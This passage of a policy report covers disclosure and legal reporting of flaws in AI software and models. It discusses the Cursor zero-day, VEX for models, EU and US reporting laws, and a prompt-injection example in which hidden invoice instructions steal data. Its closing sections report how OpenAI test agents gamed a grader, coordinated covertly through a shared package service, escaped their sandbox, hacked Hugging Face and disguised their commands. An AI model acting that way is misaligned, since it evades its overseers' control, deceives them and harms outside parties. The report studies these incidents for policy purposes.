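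JFrog could show that these reports were false by reading the source code. A false report about a model's behaviour is harder to refute, because a few failed attempts to reproduce it prove little. A successful attempt can also mislead, because the model may have invented the "private" data it reveals, as DeepSeek said had happened in the Inception case. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, are developing a tool that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist. It would have caught much of the SQLite batch, but a report about learned behaviour may not mention any code.

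Invented reports have also become harder to recognise. According to Cybersecurity Dive, GitHub's Madison Ficorilli said that most AI-written reports since the spring had been valid, but that the bad ones were now so convincing that fixing the supposed flaw could be quicker than disproving it. Fixing a flaw without confirming it may work when a program is missing a check, but nobody would retrain a model because of an unconfirmed report.

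A large organisation may also struggle to find the right team to handle a real flaw. NVIDIA's Deana O'Meara told the CVE Program's forum that this gets harder as volume grows, and called for better attribution and routing. CISA's Daniel Larson described AI tools finding flaws in abandoned projects and shared components where it was unclear who was responsible for assigning an identifier.

#### Fewer records with added detail

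NIST used to add severity scores and lists of affected products to every CVE record in its National Vulnerability Database, a process it calls enrichment. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST could not keep up even after enriching a record of nearly 42,000 in 2025 (NIST, 2026). Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to three groups: vulnerabilities that CISA lists as exploited, those in software the federal government uses, and those in software that meets a federal definition of "critical" (The Hacker News, 2026). NIST still lists the rest but does not schedule them for immediate enrichment. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record.

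A new agent framework from a small company could easily fall outside all three groups. Its CVE record would then depend on what the CNA had entered. If the CNA left out the product's standard name or listed the wrong versions, scanning tools might not match the record to the copies customers were running. Popular frameworks are more likely to qualify than small ones, so the effect on AI software is probably uneven.

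#### The CVE Program's response

The CVE Program has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign identifiers to certain flaws that their models find. Under the pilot's rules, each company must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate it, and check for duplicates. It should also propose a fix or mitigation where feasible. If the supplier is not a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), the AI company can assign an identifier after 72 hours, as long as no other CNA has done so. This could help with AI libraries whose maintainers have no CNA. The CVE Program will review the rules after six months.

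These requirements are sensible, but they apply to only a small share of CVE records. According to KIberblick, VulnCheck had attributed 442 records to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Most of the others came from many researchers and companies who don't have to follow the pilot's rules. People within the program disagree about whether it can handle the volume. CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said in August that the program would find a way to grow, while Katie Noble, a member of the program's board, said she did not think it could keep up.

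### Cursor and the case for publishing an unfixed flaw

On 15 December 2025, the AI security company Mindgard told Cursor about a flaw in the Windows version of its code editor. When a user opened a project, Cursor looked for the program Git in several places, including the project's own folder. If that folder contained a malicious program with Git's name, Cursor ran it without asking. The flaw was in the application and did not involve a model's behaviour.

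Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* recounts the next seven months. Cursor did not confirm the first report, and later blamed this on a failure in its automated system. Mindgard resubmitted the report through HackerOne, where it was closed as out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the flaw and passed the details to Cursor. Mindgard then asked repeatedly for updates and got no answer. It published on 14 July 2026, 211 days after its first report, and said the latest version it had tested was still vulnerable.

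#### The argument for publishing

People can't protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about. Mindgard advised users to open unfamiliar projects only in an isolated environment and told companies how to block the malicious program. The flaw was also simple enough for someone else to find. After seven months of near silence, Mindgard had little reason to expect another private message to help.

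Mindgard also rejected Cursor's reason for closing the report, arguing in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) that whether a flaw qualifies for a bounty is a separate question from whether customers need a fix. Makers of several other developer tools had already fixed the same kind of flaw, and developers expect to be able to open a folder without running its contents.

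#### The vendor's reply and the argument against

Cursor first told a reporter that it was "addressing this", according to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*. It then defended its decision in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), saying that customers share responsibility because they choose which projects, prompts and tools to bring into the editor. It added that the attack worked only on Windows, and only if the project already contained the malicious file. Customers who expected to open hostile projects could turn on the Workspace Trust setting. Cursor accepted that it should have replied to Mindgard sooner.

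Mindgard answered that Workspace Trust was off by default and that its restricted mode disabled the AI features people used Cursor for. This is a good answer, because a user who has to turn off the product's main function to open a folder safely has no practical way to share the responsibility.

A stronger objection to Mindgard's decision than Cursor's is that the flaw was so simple that describing it told attackers how to exploit it, and users had no patch. Mindgard could have published its advice about isolated environments first and withheld the details for another few weeks, which would have helped careful users without telling attackers the name of the file. However, a vague warning is easy for users to ignore and for a vendor to deny, and Mindgard had already waited more than twice the usual 90 days. Publishing was defensible, though a warning in March, when the 90 days ran out, would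 have been better for users than silence until July.

The dates leave it unclear whether publication forced the repair. Press reports quoted Cursor as saying that it had addressed the flaw on 13 July, the day before Mindgard's article, but Cursor's own statement did not confirm a change to the code until an update in August. The approaching publication may have prompted the work, or the work may already have been under way.

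The same company handled another report in the conventional way. Researchers at Novee told Cursor about a flaw that let a malicious project run code. Cursor fixed it in February 2026, and Novee published the details on 28 April, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* (2026). Users therefore had about two months to update before the details were public.

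Publishing full details is harder to justify if the flaw is a jailbreak or a learned tendency. Cursor could completely repair its search for Git, so publication could at least lead to a real fix. If nobody knows how to remove a flaw, publishing a working prompt for it may expose users for much longer. It is then usually better to disclose that the flaw exists, which products it affects and what mitigations are available, and to give the prompt only to people who need it for testing.

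### What a public notice should tell users

An unclear notice can leave users unsure whether a flaw has been fixed. *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (2026), a post on Cursor's forum, came from a customer whose security team had suspended use of the editor after Mindgard's disclosure. The customer had found press reports of a fix but no official notice naming the fixed version. A Cursor employee pointed them to the company's statement, but they still couldn't tell whether Cursor had changed the code or was relying on Workspace Trust. Their own test suggested that the code had changed. Cursor later confirmed this in the same thread and called the criticism of its communication "fair feedback". Users need version 3.13.25 or later to get the fix.

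The public CVE record also left unclear which versions were vulnerable. VulnCheck assigned the identifier, CVE-2026-63093, three days after Mindgard published. VulnCheck's record, *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), names only version 3.2.16 in its list of affected products, although Mindgard had found the flaw in later versions too. Another field marks every unlisted version as affected, which would include the repaired one. After the record was last updated on 28 July, a scanning tool could still miss vulnerable copies or wrongly flag safe ones, depending on which field it read.

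A useful notice about an AI product would answer at least these questions:

- Which products, model versions and settings are affected? For a hosted model whose name stays the same, the notice should give dates.
- What could an attacker do, and has anyone seen real attacks?
- What has the company changed: the code, a filter, the model or only the documentation?
- Do customers have to install something, change a setting or replace a file?
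- If the repair only makes the attack rarer, how often did it work before and after, and in how many attempts?
- Does the repair protect downloaded copies and models that others have fine-tuned?

A company that runs a hosted service should answer these questions even if customers have nothing to install. Its notice may be the only one for a jailbreak, because jailbreaks may not receive a CVE identifier. OpenAI, for example, does not assign CVE identifiers to jailbreaks.

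CSET also pointed out that customers can often tell from the version number whether ordinary software has a vulnerability. With a model that each customer has adapted, the only way to find out may be to try the attack. A company may therefore have to give trusted customers a test that it would not publish.

#### VEX for models

The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a format in which a supplier states whether a known vulnerability affects its product, usually as "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". Software can read these statements, so a company that uses hundreds of components doesn't have to check each one by hand. A product can contain a vulnerable component and still be unaffected, for example if it never uses the faulty function.

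Sidhpurwala and colleagues proposed that model providers issue VEX statements too. If Corvid 3 is a fine-tuned version of the public model Rook, the suppliers in the Ledgerhand example might publish the following.

| Component | Status | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rook, original weights | Affected | Users should download the replacement |
| Rook, replacement weights | Fixed | The attack worked in none of 3,000 attempts |
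| Corvid 3 | Under investigation | Its developer started from Rook's original weights and is still testing |
| Ledgerhand, email approval off | Affected | Users should turn approval on |
| Ledgerhand, email approval on | Not affected | Nothing leaves without the user's approval |

A bookkeeping firm could act on this without understanding how the attack works. Listing several companies as "under investigation" would also have been more accurate than leaving them out, as CERT/CC did in its machine-readable file about the Inception jailbreak.

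"Fixed" is a poor description of Rook's replacement weights, because 3,000 failed attempts are still consistent with a success rate of up to 0.1%, and the rate could be higher if attackers find a better wording. A VEX statement for a model should probably have fields for the number of attempts, the number of successes and the date of the test.

VEX statements also refer to each vulnerability by an identifier, which many model flaws don't have. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggested that a new neutral body run a separate numbering system for safety problems, called Common Flaws and Exposures. A companion format, Hazards Exposure eXchange (HEX), would record whether each problem affects a given use of a model. It would also record the stage of the model's life at which the problem arose, which VEX does not normally do.

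Sidhpurwala and colleagues list "guardrails in place" and "tuned out" among the possible reasons for calling a model unaffected, but say that these reasons need more research. Guardrails on a provider's website don't apply to someone who has downloaded the weights, and further fine-tuning can bring back a flaw that the developer tuned out. In the meantime, a supplier could limit each statement that a model is unaffected to an exact copy of the weights and a named set of filters, and issue a new statement whenever either changes.

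## What does the law require to be reported, and by whom?

A company that declines to pay for a report or to assign a CVE identifier may still be legally required to tell an authority. Most of these duties begin only after someone has suffered harm or an attacker has used a flaw, and very few begin when a company learns that a flaw exists. Each law assigns the duty to a particular role, such as "manufacturer" or "provider", and the roles correspond roughly to stages of the pipeline.

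The table shows the position in December 2026. ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Rule | In force? | What triggers a report | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: exploited flaws | Since 11 September 2026 | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw in the product | Manufacturer, to a national response team and ENISA | 24 hours, with details by 72 hours |
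| Same Act: severe incidents | Since 11 September 2026 | An incident that damages, or could damage, the product's protection of important data or functions | As above | As above |
| Same Act: flaws in components | From 11 December 2027 | The manufacturer identifies the flaw | Manufacturer, to the component's maker or maintainer | None stated |
| EU AI Act: the most capable general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | A serious incident | Model's provider, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
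| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Postponed | A serious incident | System's provider, to a national authority | 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | A critical safety incident | Frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | As in California | Frontier developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
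| Illinois's SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | Frontier developer, to a state agency and the attorney general | 72 hours |

### Exploited flaws in products sold in the EU

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the Act's reporting duties have begun. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

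The Act's text on EUR-Lex defines the manufacturer as whoever markets the product under its own name, even if another company built it or the product is free. The manufacturer has to report a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, only if a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. The manufacturer therefore does not have to report a vulnerability that a researcher has only demonstrated on their own account.

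The initial warning can be brief. The 72-hour notification describes the flaw, the attack and any protective measures, and a final report is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The manufacturer must also warn affected users, and the response team may do so if the manufacturer is too slow.

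The deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says a customer's complaint or a press report can start them, and that the duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. The continuing duty matters for old AI libraries that people still run.

Under the Commission's guidance, as Addleshaw Goddard summarises it, a manufacturer must report a flaw in another company's component if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. If they have exploited it only in other products, reporting is voluntary. The guidance isn't binding, but authorities will probably follow it.

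It is less clear whether model weights count as a component. The Act defines components as software or hardware, and software as something that "consists of computer code". Weights are numbers, which raises the same problem as the word "Product" in the CVE rules. A model that comes with its own loading code fits the definition more easily.

Researchers have no duty to report, but they may report any vulnerability to a national response team or ENISA. If they report active exploitation, the team must inform the manufacturer. A researcher whose messages to a vendor go unanswered, as Mindgard's did, could use this route if attacks have begun.

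### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market, while a "deployer" uses a system professionally.

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
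- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

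The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets more exact deadlines. An initial report is due within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The Code's definition of a cybersecurity breach includes cyberattacks and models copying their own weights elsewhere.

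Providers of high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, must report serious incidents to national authorities. A deployer that identifies such an incident must immediately tell the provider. EU legislators have agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 or later, so these reporting duties have little practical effect for now.

### State and federal rules in the United States

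California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury.
2. Harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways such as helping to make a biological weapon.
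3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
4. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

Only the fourth kind does not require actual harm. Ordinary data theft through a prompt injection would almost never fit any of the four. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

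SB 53 excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not "materially contribute", so a developer might argue that an agent framework was the real cause. New York's law, according to the State Senate's bill text, likewise does not prevent a large developer from asserting that another person or factor was responsible. Neither law requires the framework's maker to report anything unless it is also a frontier developer.

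New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The state has already opened a registration portal and announced an enforcement unit (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). The Act's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait for a full investigation. Illinois applies the same standard (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026) and also requires independent safety audits (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*).

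Federal measures have mostly encouraged information sharing. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a centre where companies and agencies could exchange information about AI threats, and asked agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector. Carnegie Mellon University says recent federal initiatives have called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. These recommendations do not themselves require developers to report flaws. California and New York would each let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if the state judged it at least as strict.

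### What the UK and ETSI standards ask

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. ETSI, a European standards body, based the European standard EN 304 223 on it. Both divide security work between developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who embed or deploy one in their own infrastructure. A separate role, the data custodian, controls permissions and the integrity of data.

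Developers are supposed to provide security updates where possible and tell operators about them. Operators then pass the updates on to users. The words "where possible" allow for flaws that retraining cannot fully remove, and for these the developer should have another plan for reducing the risk. Both developers and operators should publish a vulnerability disclosure policy.

This division of duties matches the development pipeline more closely than the Cyber Resilience Act's focus on a single manufacturer, and it gives those who deploy a system their own duties. But one company can hold several roles. A business that fine-tunes a downloaded model and runs it on its own servers is both developer and operator, so it cannot wait for the original publisher to act.

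### One flaw under the EU rules

Suppose the maker of Ledgerhand, the invented bookkeeping assistant, sells a desktop version in the EU, and this version still follows instructions hidden in invoices. The application sends invoices to Corvid 3, which another company runs on its own servers.

In November 2026, a researcher demonstrates the attack on their own account and tells both companies. Neither has to notify an authority, because nobody malicious has used the flaw.

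At 9:00 on 1 December, a customer sends Ledgerhand's maker proof that a criminal has stolen a list of unpaid accounts this way. The maker must file an early warning by 9:00 on 2 December and a fuller notification by 9:00 on 4 December. If, on 5 December, it releases an update that requires approval for every email, the final report is due by 19 December. The theft may also count as a severe incident, which would require another final report by 4 January.

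| Party | Role under the Cyber Resilience Act | Role under the AI Act | Must it report the theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledgerhand's maker | Manufacturer | Provider of a system, but not a high-risk one | Yes, under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Corvid's developer | Probably none for a service it only hosts | Provider of a general-purpose model | Only if Corvid has systemic risk and the theft is a serious incident |
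| The customer, a bookkeeping firm | User | Deployer | Under neither Act, though data protection law may require a report within 72 hours |

Ledgerhand's maker would still have to report if it said the weakness was in Corvid, because the criminal exploited the flaw in Ledgerhand. Attributing the flaw to deployment, by blaming the customer for leaving email approval off, would be a weak excuse because "off" was the default setting. If the maker is a small enterprise, it cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but it still has to report.

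It is less clear whether Corvid is part of the product. Remote processing counts as part of a product only if the manufacturer developed it or is responsible for its development. Thomas Murray says the Commission's guidance distinguishes this from outside services, which the manufacturer must check with due care. Corvid would probably be an outside service, but a server that Ledgerhand's maker built to process invoices would be part of Ledgerhand.

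Now suppose another company uses a downloaded copy of Corvid in its own product and finds the same weakness before any attack. From December 2027, if the weights count as a component, that company would have to tell Corvid's developer, fix the problem in its own product, and share any code or documentation for its fix. This duty would do the most to get AI flaws reported back up the supply chain, and it also depends the most on whether weights are "software".

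### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the hosting platform Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study the attack.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents were taking part in ExploitGym, a test of whether they can exploit software vulnerabilities. Some had been given impossible tasks by mistake and started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared service for downloading software packages, and used it as a message board. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

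METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated grader worked, and less to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the answers they needed, but wrongly believed that the grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators had thought the agents were after the test's solutions.

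The attack depended on several flaws, and no single company or pipeline stage accounts for all of them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. IBTimes UK adds that two flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processor exposed credentials and let the attackers run code. Training had also produced models that would pursue a passing score well outside their assigned task.

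METR had unusual access, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR also relied heavily on AI agents it called "often-unreliable" to read more than a thousand long transcripts. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for its experiments.

#### How it became public

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the attacker. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been told.

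In August, OpenAI staff described the message boards at a security conference, as Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI and METR published separate accounts on the 26th.

#### California's suit and the EU inquiries

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. Neither claim depends on SB 53's reporting rules. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says the state wants court-ordered changes, the return of any improper profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

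The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators of more than 80. The larger figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

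Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the AI Act's research exemption covered such tests.

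### Is a failure during internal testing reportable?

#### In California

Three of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident require injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth, deception of the developer, requires no injury and excludes only evaluations designed to elicit that deception. ExploitGym tested hacking ability, not whether agents would falsify records of what they had done. KQED reads SB 53 as not requiring OpenAI to report the break-in, on the grounds that the law covers only incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of evaluation, but that reasoning does not fit the fourth category.

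METR found that agents had done this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, disguising some of their commands as different ones. OpenAI could reply that the falsification was small in scale and aimed at a grader instead of its safety monitoring. Its strongest argument would probably be that the falsification did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. KQED may therefore be right that no report was due, but the evaluation exclusion is not a convincing reason.

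#### In the EU

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its release. It separately exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. The pre-release exemption arguably applies here because OpenAI was running an internal evaluation and at least one of the models was not public. Companies also need to be able to test models for dangerous abilities before release, and regulating each failed test could discourage such testing.

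The case against has three main parts:

- GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If OpenAI was already offering it in the EU, the test did not come before that model's release.
- The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the life of a general-purpose model as beginning with its main training run. On that view, duties to manage systemic risk can apply before release.
- The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents attacked a real company over the internet. This is the weakest part, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system's intended purpose, which an accidental escape is not.

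The case for the exemption therefore looks fairly strong for the internal model and much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. It would help if OpenAI could establish which model did what, but hundreds of agents had shared their work.

Even if the exemption did not apply, the break-in would have to be reported only if it was a serious incident. Nobody died, and Hugging Face reported no effect on customers' content beyond access to five datasets. The Code of Practice is voluntary, so it cannot extend the Act to testing that the Act exempts, even though the Code counts cyberattacks as serious incidents.

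The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties did not apply to the July attack because they began two months later. If a similar attack happened now, it would be unclear whether manufacturers had to report the software flaws that the agents exploited, because an AI agent that nobody told to attack may not count as a "malicious actor". A manufacturer could avoid this question by reporting the attack as a severe incident, which does not require malice.

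### What still goes unreported

Neither the person who discovers a reliable jailbreak nor the model's developer has a general duty to tell anyone about it. Several of these laws may require a report if a criminal later uses the jailbreak to cause deaths, but that is too late to help the victims, and perhaps too late to help other developers whose models have the same flaw.

The Cyber Resilience Act goes furthest towards earlier warnings. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to tell component makers about known flaws and publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed. But a model developer that cannot fix a flaw may not have to publish anything about it, and the duty to tell component makers does not require it to contact each company that has built on its model.

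If the law required every known flaw to be reported to an authority, regulators would have to handle near-duplicate reports and store reports securely, problems FLARE-AI's designers also faced. A narrower duty could cover reproducible flaws that a developer cannot promptly fix and knows affect other companies' products.

Incidents can also go unreported because nobody notices them. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it may never start for a company with poor monitoring. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries cover only the risks the developer has assessed, so they may omit some escapes from test environments.

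The reports may do little to help others find the cause. California's reports must include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but they need not identify the component that failed. The Cyber Resilience Act does require final reports on severe incidents to include the likely threat or root cause. California's reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027, so a company that uses the same model may not learn of the problem.

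METR wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases, preferably with independent researchers. According to The Decoder, investigators would try to determine how an agent's motives arose from its training and deployment. This would provide the attribution that most reporting laws don't require. But without a legal right of access, investigators can study only what the company agrees to show. In the July case, OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.
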